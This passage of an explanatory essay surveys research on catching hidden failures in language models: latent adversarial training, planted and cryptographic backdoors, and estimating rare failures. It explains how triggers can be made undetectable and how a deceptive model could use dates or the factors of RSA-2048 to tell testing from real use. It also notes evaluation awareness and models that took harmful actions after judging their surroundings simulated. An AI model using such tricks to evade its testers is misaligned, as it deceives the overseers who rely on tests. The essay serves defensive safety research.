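If one input in 10,000 fits the description and the model would fail on half of those, the penalty is 0.00005. If α is "an input on which the model fails", the probability of failure given α is 1, and the probability of α is the model's failure rate. Such a description is allowed, but whoever estimates the probabilities must then work out the failure rate without any help from it. Hubinger proposes that a stronger version of the same model make the estimates, with people helping at first. That version would have to predict what the model does on inputs that nobody can build, so Hubinger concludes that the plan is unlikely to work without much better ways of seeing inside models.

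### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is a concrete version of this idea in which the adversary changes the model's hidden activations instead of describing a situation in words. Split a network at one layer, so that the lower part f turns an input x into a hidden state f(x), and the upper part g turns that state into an answer. A latent perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to the hidden state. Training then solves

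min over θ of the average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ],

where θ stands for the weights, yᵢ is the right answer to example i, L is the loss, and ε limits the length of δ. This is the objective that Mądry and colleagues used for images, with the change moved from the pixels to a hidden layer. When the change applies to the token vectors at the bottom of a language model, researchers call it an embedding-space perturbation.

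The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches for δ by projected gradient descent. The backward pass stops at the chosen layer. If δ becomes longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε. With ε = 1, a δ of (1.2, 0.9) has length 1.5, so the projection divides it by 1.5 to give (0.8, 0.6). Hidden states can take any values, so the search needs no shortlists or rounding to real tokens. After a few steps, the outer loop keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed state.

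A toy version of an earlier example shows why this can be easier than searching over prompts. Suppose a model answers wrongly if a prompt contains both "blooming" and "flower". Let a and b be 1 if the respective word is present and 0 if not, and suppose the model computes

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

and makes more mistakes as h rises. As before, adding only one of the words gives a token search no signal, because h stays at 0. An adversary that acts on h directly can raise it to 0.5 and see mistakes become more likely. Training can then weaken the link between h and the mistakes, although nobody has found out which words were involved.

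### Removing triggers without finding them

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether this works on planted triggers. They trained models on tampered data, then trained them further on clean data without the triggers. During this further training, they perturbed either a hidden layer or the input (pixels or token vectors). As a control, they tried random changes to the hidden layer.

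They ran each method with several values of ε and plotted ordinary accuracy against robustness. The best trade-offs form a curve, and the area under it measures how good a method is. For an image classifier with eight planted triggers, every point on the curve came from perturbing the hidden layer. Perturbing the hidden layer improved the area by 68 percent more than perturbing pixels did, both on 18 kinds of attack not used in training and on triggers made of a pasted patch. For triggers that were ordinary features of a photograph, the advantage was only 1.5 percent. Training on small pixel changes usually made the network more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar attacks.

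The results on text were weaker. On Redwood Research's injury data, the advantage was about 1 percent for both planted triggers and attacks written by people. The third test used Llama 2 7B, with eight keywords that each set off a nonsense string. Perturbing the hidden layer removed these triggers better than perturbing token vectors when Casper and colleagues used one dataset for the clean-up, but worse with another. With some settings, all three methods, including random changes, strengthened the triggers, and a developer who didn't know the keywords would have had no way to notice.

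Casper's method pushes the model away from the right answer without specifying a wrong one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, targeted a specific unacceptable answer instead. The inner loop searches for the δ that makes that answer most likely, and the outer loop trains the model to give the acceptable answer despite the perturbation. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer.

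They tried this on five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. On four of the five, answers to prompts with the keyword averaged −8.6 at the start, −4.7 after ordinary training on preferred answers, and 2.0 after the same training with latent perturbations. After latent training, these four averaged 4.1 without the keyword, so it still had some effect. On the fifth model, ordinary training strengthened the keyword's effect.

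The gradient searches in *ToxScreen* and the Trojan Detection Challenge never recovered a planted trigger, so suppressing most of a trigger's effect without recovering it is an advance. But Sheshadri and colleagues needed a collection of harmful text as a target, so a developer must have a rough idea of the hidden behavior. They also could confirm their success only because they knew the keywords.

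Perturbing states also takes much less computation than searching for words. The defense R2D2 runs GCG throughout training to produce new attack strings. On Llama 2, it took about 6,600 times as much computation as plain training to refuse. Perturbing token vectors and hidden layers took 9 times as much as plain training and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

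| Test | Original model | Trained to refuse | Trained to refuse under perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Complies with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The judge that counted successful attacks may have counted too many, and the researchers could still get around the training by hand.

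Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent perturbations to help models unlearn dangerous knowledge, then retrained the models repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered 75 percent of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60 percent after unlearning with perturbations. Most of the knowledge apparently remained in both cases, though it was somewhat harder to recover after unlearning with perturbations.

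### The cost in ordinary performance

The 2.5-point drop on MMLU occurred despite a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers on ordinary conversations. Without such a correction, the damage can be worse. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that the method needs more than 150,000 training examples and, citing earlier work, warns that it can severely degrade a model's usefulness. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes extensive extra training on harmless data as necessary to offset the losses. Both papers promote a rival method that trains models on character traits, which is a reason to stress these drawbacks, but Sheshadri and colleagues also found the extra training important for keeping the process stable.

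Developers can choose how much usefulness to give up. In experiments on Llama 3 8B, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) varied how strongly training held the model to its old answers. At settings where the model complied with harmless requests almost as often as the original, the paper's new method made it as robust as earlier kinds of adversarial training did. Some of the lost usefulness therefore comes from the training recipe, and the loss may keep shrinking. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed.

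Another drawback doesn't show up in test scores. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B by how their hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in these differences in the version with latent adversarial training, compared with 54 percent in the ordinary version and 49 percent in a version trained with embedding-space perturbations.

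The researchers then erased each model's own main refusal direction and sent each model 520 requests. The latent-trained model refused 17 percent of them, the ordinary model 20 percent and the embedding-trained model 38 percent. The difference between 17 and 20 percent could be chance, but 38 percent is clearly higher. The perturbations concentrated refusal, although Abbas and colleagues had expected them to spread it across many directions and so make it harder to remove.

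### States that no prompt produces

A hidden state is reachable if some input produces it. The adversary in latent adversarial training can choose any state within ε of the one it starts from, and most of these may be unreachable. A failure at an unreachable state may be a false alarm.

If ε is large enough, the adversary can make any useful model fail. Suppose the right answer to "What color is the sky?" is "blue", and another prompt of the same length is an instruction to write "green". Once ε exceeds the distance between the two prompts' hidden states, the adversary can turn the first state into the second, and the model will write "green". Training would then penalize the model for following a legitimate instruction. No model can give both answers from the same state, so a large ε violates Christiano's first condition.

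Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove more generally that an adversary who can choose the input vectors freely can get any output from the blocks used in most modern language models. Each of these blocks adds a correction to its input, and a normalization step keeps the correction within fixed bounds. Suppose a block works on a single number x, and its correction always lies between −2 and 2. The output is then at most 10 when x = 8 and at least 10 when x = 12. Because the output changes continuously with x, it must equal 10 somewhere in between. The same argument works for any other target, and a theorem about continuous functions extends it to long lists of numbers.

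With suitable input vectors, a transformer can therefore produce any output, whatever its training. Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025. This output isn't evidence that GPT-2 knew the sentence. A failure under unlimited embedding-space perturbation is equally uninformative, because the same failure can be produced in every transformer. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the proof doesn't apply directly to prompts, which must consist of real tokens.

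### Tracing a state back to a prompt

If a tester could convert a harmful hidden state into the prompt that produces it, they could run that prompt to find out whether the failure was real. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) makes this sound possible by proving that, with probability 1, a transformer language model never gives two different prompts exactly the same hidden state at the last token.

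The proof uses the distance between two prompts' states, which is a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area. The researchers construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it. The researchers also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state in any model they tested.

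They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. In these models, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. SIPIT therefore tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V trials, whereas trying whole prompts could take Vᵀ.

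SIPIT recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds, so using gradients to choose the order made the search about 140 times faster. This fits the earlier evidence that gradients matter more when good candidates are rare, since only one token is correct at each position.

However, the theorem guarantees only that different prompts produce different states, so a perturbed state may not correspond to any prompt. Similarly, doubling different whole numbers always gives different results, but no whole number doubles to 7. SIPIT also tolerates small errors. If the states for two candidate tokens are 0.2 apart, an error of less than 0.1 can't make it choose the wrong one. After a perturbation that small, SIPIT would therefore recover the tester's original prompt, not a hidden trigger.

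*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on this work to study steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. Only finitely many prompts fit within a model's length limit, so prompts can produce only finitely many hidden states. If these reachable states were the numbers 1, 2 and 3, adding 0.4173 to any of them would miss all three. The paper proves that steering almost surely misses every reachable state, even when the vector comes from the model's own activations. A vector chosen to hit a reachable state exactly at one token will almost surely miss at the next.

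The same counting argument applies to the perturbations in latent adversarial training, but it matters little by itself if no prompt produces a perturbed state exactly. A network's output changes smoothly with its hidden state, so a prompt that produces a state close enough to the perturbed one would cause nearly the same behavior. Counting doesn't rule out such prompts. There are only countably many fractions, yet there is one within a millionth of any number. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 and room for 8,192 tokens has about 10⁴¹⁸⁰⁰ possible prompts. If the hidden state at one token has 4,096 numbers and each has ten possible levels, there are only 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations of levels. Whether prompts come close to most of these combinations is an empirical question.

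Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close a prompt's states can get to steered ones, but their experiments offer some evidence. They steered three small models on 10 prompts for each of two vectors and gave the resulting states to SIPIT. No token came close to matching, even at the first position. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally. This test can find only prompts of the same length, so they also put up to 64 example exchanges before the prompt. The states moved further from the steered ones as they added examples.

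With enough examples, though, the prompts made the model misbehave in much the same way as steering had, through different hidden states. A failure in an unreachable state can therefore still point to one that a prompt can cause, and a tester can follow it up by searching for any prompt that produces the same behavior, even if the hidden state differs.

### Whether false alarms are harmless

Casper and colleagues accept that many perturbed states are unreachable, but they see this as an advantage because the search can cover failures for which nobody would have found an input. A model that behaves well in every state within ε also behaves well in the reachable states within ε, so on this view training on unreachable states is at worst wasted effort.

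It can be worse than that, because some of the effort makes the model less useful, as the MMLU scores show. The protection also covers only states close to the training examples, and gradient search may miss the worst of these. There is no guarantee against a trigger that moves the hidden state further than ε. The strengthened triggers in the Llama 2 experiments are harder to accept as a tradeoff, because the training made the model worse in exactly the cases it was meant to fix.

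Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training on 572 harmful requests. A simple prompt attack that succeeded 93 percent of the time on the original model never succeeded on this one, but steering still worked 91 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent on the original. Casper and colleagues never meant to protect models from people who can alter their hidden states, so this isn't necessarily a defect, and resistance to prompts matters more for their purpose. Judged by steering alone, however, the two models would have seemed almost equally unsafe, despite their very different responses to the prompt attack.

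False alarms are therefore more damaging in a test than in training. During training, a developer can measure how much performance drops and reduce ε if the drop is too large. A release test, such as one based on Shulman's idea of inducing a false belief, has no such safeguard. Suppose a perturbation makes 95 percent of dangerous models fail, but also 90 percent of harmless ones. A tester who thought a model had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 51 percent after seeing it fail.

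### Choosing the layer and the limit

In the "blooming flower" example, an adversary that acts on a and b, starting from 0, has to raise their sum above 1 before h changes, and the slope is zero until then. The shortest perturbation that does this raises both equally and is longer than 0.71. With ε = 0.6, the adversary can't trigger the failure from the layer that holds a and b, but can easily do so from the layer that holds h. If it acts on the final scores for each answer, it can raise the score of a wrong answer in any model, with or without a trigger.

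The best layer to perturb therefore comes after the model detects the trigger but before it determines its answer. A developer looking for an unknown trigger can't tell which layer that is. Casper and colleagues compared results across layers and chose an early one in each language model, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, which makes the choice of layer less important.

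The same ε is also larger in some layers than in others, relative to the distances between states. Among the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared in Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. An ε of 0.1 is a hundred times the smallest gap in the first layer, but less than a sixth of the smallest gap in the last. Casper and colleagues rescaled the distances to allow for differences between neurons but saw no clear benefit. They found no principled way to choose ε, and both teams chose values by trying several.

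A developer could calibrate ε by planting triggers in copies of the model and measuring how far each one moves the hidden state at every layer. An ε smaller than these distances would miss the planted triggers, and one large enough to turn one ordinary prompt's hidden state into another's would penalize correct answers. If the triggers move the hidden state at some layer farther than the distance between ordinary prompts, no ε will work there. The developer would then have to restrict the perturbation's direction as well as its length, for instance to directions in which real prompts differ.

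## Triggers too hard to find and situations too hard to fake

In Paul Christiano's standard example of a trigger that no search can find, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, the product of two large primes. When Hubinger discussed the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* in 2019, nobody had published the factors, though he thought somebody probably would one day. Until then the model would pass every test, even if the tester understood exactly how it worked.

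### Easy to check, hard to find

No one who had publicly tried to find the factors had succeeded, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication. Each factor has about 309 digits, so long multiplication needs around 95,000 single-digit products, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

An example with a smaller number shows why gradients don't help. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its input contains two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. The only such pair is 83 and 97. The model behaves equally well on 83 × 96, 82 × 97 and every other wrong pair, so its behavior gives a search no gradient to follow.

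With white-box access, a tester might locate the multiplication inside the model and try to shrink the gap between the product and 8,051, but the gap is a poor guide to the factors. For example, 50 × 161 misses by only 1, yet neither number is near a factor. If the search allows fractions, gradient descent quickly finds exact solutions such as 80 × 100.6375, but there are infinitely many of these, and rounding this one gives 8,080. A finer score rescued Thompson's search because a slightly better circuit was a good starting point for finding an even better one, but a nearly correct product doesn't help find the factors.

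Hubinger notes that the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A model could even use a condition that nobody knows to be satisfiable, in which case a tester who found the check couldn't tell a real threat from code that will never run. With RSA-2048, the tester would know the danger is real because the factors exist. Describing the input with a pseudo-input avoids the search for an actual one, but somebody still has to work out what the model would do if it received such an input.

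### What a hidden trigger can withstand

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into theorems in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications and will test the classifier before using it. The company wants to sell guaranteed approval to certain applicants, who would only have to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

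The first method uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The tampered classifier gives its normal answers unless the input contains a valid signature. The second method hides a pattern in the random numbers that the company uses to set up the network. The company can then train the network exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's own data.

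| | Signature method | Random-number method |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks | Any classifier | Two kinds with one hidden layer and random features |
| What no efficient tester can do without the key | Find an input on which the tampered and original classifiers differ | Tell whether the company tampered with the network |
| Does this hold if the tester has the weights? | Yes, but the tester may notice the signature check | Yes, even with the training data as well |
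| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or (for the other network) a problem called sparse PCA is |
| After seeing one triggered input | The tester still can't make another | The tester can trigger any input |

The signature method is black-box undetectable, meaning that a tester who can only query the classifier can't tell that anything is wrong. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient method can find the signed inputs, so gradient search is no better than random sampling. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so a tester who reads the weights might find and remove it.

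White-box undetectability is much stronger, since reading the weights doesn't help detect the tampering either. A gradient search may still find ordinary failure inputs in a tampered network, but it must find about as many in an untampered one, or the difference would reveal the tampering.

This result also limits what any test of robustness can certify. Suppose a training method leaves no adversarial inputs. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier in which every input has a failure input nearby, and no efficient test will distinguish it from one trained honestly.

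The bank may not be able to remove the trigger by training the network further. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero with respect to its weights, whatever the loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the classifier's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the change that sets off the trigger. Or it could supply the random numbers for training itself and require proof that the company used them.

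The white-box proofs cover networks far simpler than a language model. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, using cryptographic triggers designed so that a tester could not set them off even with white-box access.

### Cryptography in 2026

All these guarantees depend on problems staying hard to solve, and AI systems attacked several such problems in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

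RSA encryption is secure only if factoring is hard, so Christiano's trigger may be easier to find than it looked. A developer who could secretly factor RSA-2048 would also have a good test, because a model waiting for the factors might take them as proof that it was time to act. But a trigger's designer can choose a different puzzle. According to the same announcement, the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use other mathematics.

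Goldwasser's signature method also works with essentially any signature scheme, and one-way functions are enough to build one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme. The attack would threaten any trigger built on HAWK, but triggers can be built on other schemes instead.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October 2026, sounds more threatening, but it does not rule out one-way functions. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. One-way functions require only that no polynomial-time method can reverse them, and many running times fall between polynomial and exponential. A running time of 2 to the power *n*/log₂*n*, for example, is less than exponential but still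 means about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. Nobody had derived the existence of one-way functions from the hypothesis either.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is to find a short step from one point to another. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), discusses a new attack by Anthropic that would need a quantum computer. It works on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers use because they make encryption more efficient. Attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential, but CIRG also describes these as attacks on structured lattices.

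Goldwasser's white-box proof uses arbitrary lattices, without that structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems of this kind, and CIRG says that other findings in the same collection strengthen the theory behind these systems. None of these announcements mentions sparse PCA, the assumption behind the other white-box proof. RSA-2048 itself is therefore the example most likely to have been weakened in 2026, and the theorems look about as secure as before.

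### Whether training could produce such a trigger

One could fairly object that a trigger like this would not arise by accident. Gradient descent strengthens the parts of a network that lower its loss on the training data. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 would never succeed during training, so it would never affect the loss, and gradient descent would not build it.

This is probably right about a dedicated circuit. It doesn't help a bank whose supplier is dishonest, and it doesn't rule out a model that picks its own trigger by reasoning. A model trying to hide that knew about RSA-2048 could decide to wait until it saw the factors. It would need to plan and to multiply large numbers, perhaps with a calculator, and training rewards both skills for other reasons. But the intention to wait would have to be present in the model during testing, and researchers might be able to find it, as Christiano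 hoped they could with transparency.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, explains in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* why the two cases call for different theories. If an attacker may choose the trigger freely, a defender can't in general do better than guessing. The attacker can take two functions that agree on nearly every input and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the honest one, so a defender who examines one of them can't tell whether it was tampered with. To give the defender a chance, the researchers assume that the attacker gets a random trigger before building the tampered function.

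A deceptive model differs from an honest one in its reasoning, including its reasoning about whether it is in training. The center calls this difference challenging to formalize. The impossibility results for planted triggers therefore don't carry over directly to a model that deceives its developers of its own accord. Such a model might be easier to catch, because a tester can look for that reasoning.

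### Telling a test from real use

A deceptive model doesn't need cryptography if it can recognize real use another way, and Hubinger suggests it could use the date. A model that has read a lot of web text could behave well unless its input seemed to come from a later period than its training data. The Inside View's later interview, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, also discusses the idea that a model able to misbehave in many contexts may be a closer analogy to real deception than a model with one fixed trigger.

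Testers can type a false date at the top of a prompt, but inventing a month of future news in which thousands of articles, prices and sports results all agree is much harder. They can supply some kinds of real evidence instead, for example by connecting the model to the internet, but the test may then do real damage, as Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises did. A real opportunity to escape human control, the case that worried Soares, would be the most dangerous evidence to supply.

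This problem is easier than factoring in one respect, because a model's judgment about where it is can change gradually, whereas a number either is a factor or isn't. The model usually has to weigh many weak clues, and each can shift its judgment a little. Mythos 5, for example, wrote much more often that its target might be real after Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. Gradient-based search can make use of such gradual changes. A tester could train a probe to detect the model's belief that it is in real use, then search for prompts that raise the probe's score, much as Graham and colleagues did with a model that answered wrongly when it suspected an audit. However, it is hard to get reliable examples of that belief to train the probe on.

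Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is already common enough for developers to report on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. These signs don't show that the model behaves better when tested, and the effect can go the other way. For instance, the two newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulated exercise took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. If they would have held back in a real setting, the test overstated the danger, whereas testing a deceptive model would understate it.

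This matters for gradient search because an optimized prompt may itself help the model detect that it is being tested. Zou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues didn't measure this, because they scored prompts only by the model's answers. But there is good reason to suspect that gibberish reveals a test. A simple filter for improbable text removed most of GCG's successes, and a language model can estimate how probable a text is at least as well as the filter can. If gibberish made up half of all test prompts and one in 10,000 prompts in real use, its presence in a prompt would multiply the odds that the prompt was a test by 5,000. Prompts sampled from real conversations don't have this problem, although questions that testers write by hand might.

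If a prompt looks like a test and the model behaves well as a result, the prompt scores badly and the search drops it. But if every prompt in the batch looks like a test and none produces even a hint of misbehavior, they all score the same and the search has no direction. Testers could penalize prompts that a probe marks as test-like, but the search might then find prompts that the model still recognizes as tests and the probe misses. A useful first experiment would run the same probe on optimized and sampled prompts and compare the scores.

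### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

A tester who can't find a failure may still be able to estimate how likely it is. The simplest estimate uses only the number of tests passed. Suppose that a model passes *m* tests, that people then use it *n* times, and that the tests are indistinguishable from real use. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in use is

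n / (m + n + 1).

After a model passes a million tests, the estimated chance that it misbehaves at least once is about 0.1 percent over a thousand uses and 99.9 percent over a billion. The starting assumption is pessimistic, but Hubinger describes a kind of model that would justify it. This model has no trigger and misbehaves at random, rarely enough that it could pass testing and misbehave later. Its chance of passing a million tests and then misbehaving at least once in a billion uses is highest if it misbehaves about seven times per billion uses. At that rate, it would pass all the tests 99.3 percent of the time and then almost certainly misbehave in use.

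Brief tests of Thompson's circuit have the same weakness, since a five-second trial has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of catching a glitch that happens once a day.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a project Christiano advised, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for better estimates for neural networks. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompts, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each combination of model and prompt type, they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

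To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, and random sampling with that many runs would almost never produce the target token. The measured probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in the full set of prompts.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If the original distribution gives prompt *x* a probability of p(x) and the new one gives it q(x), each occurrence of that output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model fails only when it sees a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who puts the word in half the prompts and draws 1,000 will see about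 500 failures. Each counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, which matches the true rate of one in a million.

Gradients supply the new distribution. The first method averages the gradient of the target token's score over many prompts, to learn which tokens at each position tend to raise it. It then draws the token at position *i* with probability proportional to

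pᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token)/T),

where sᵢ is the average slope and T controls how strongly the slopes count. This method treats each position separately, so it can miss a token that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. The second method takes a random walk through whole prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token, as GCG does, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that keeps the final correction valid.

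The other two methods work even if no sample produces the rare output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the better of them, records the model's last hidden state on many prompts and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part. Suppose the target token needs both parts to be unusually high, and each is high in one prompt in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 prompts will probably not include one where both are high, but the million possible pairs will include about one. About 65,000 samples can yield 4.3 billion combinations.

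Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the simplest method, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models and the one that uses a random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. Both methods use gradients, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the gradients added.

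Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Many estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so before scoring they rescaled each method's results using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real tester wouldn't have those probabilities, and they propose a loss that stays finite at zero.

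Parulekar and Liu also moved the search from prompts to hidden states, because searches over prompts often found no example of the rarest outputs. Their method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the method discards the states that fall short, copies the rest and shifts the copies slightly. The gradient used for these shifts keeps the states typical of the model, while the rising thresholds move them toward the failure.

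When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method beats QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates count much more, QLD can do better because it tends to guess too high, an error that a developer worried about catastrophe might prefer. This method also depends on a fitted description of which hidden states are typical. Some of those states may be unreachable, so the method can assign a positive probability to a failure that no prompt causes.

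For now these are demonstrations on very small models. Wu and Hilton considered only prompts whose tokens are drawn independently and single-token failures, which a developer could filter out. The failures people worry about involve long answers or actions in the world.

Wu and Hilton still think that methods like QLD deserve more work, because importance sampling fails whenever the search does. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but its probability can be estimated at about one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random. That estimate relies on knowledge of how the model works, which QLD doesn't use. If a planted signature check adds nothing to the last hidden state on any sampled prompt, QLD gets the same states and gives the same estimate with or without the check. A better method would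 have to follow the calculation through the earlier layers, where the check takes place.

To catch a deceptive model, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution of prompts wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. If a model fails only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, even a perfect estimate of its failure rate would be extremely small, because a random pair of 309-digit numbers has almost no chance of being those factors. Yet the failure would become likely once somebody published them. The tester would therefore have to treat any probability above zero as alarming. Wu and Hilton accept this, and add that catastrophe must then be defined so strictly that a harmless model could never meet the definition by accident.
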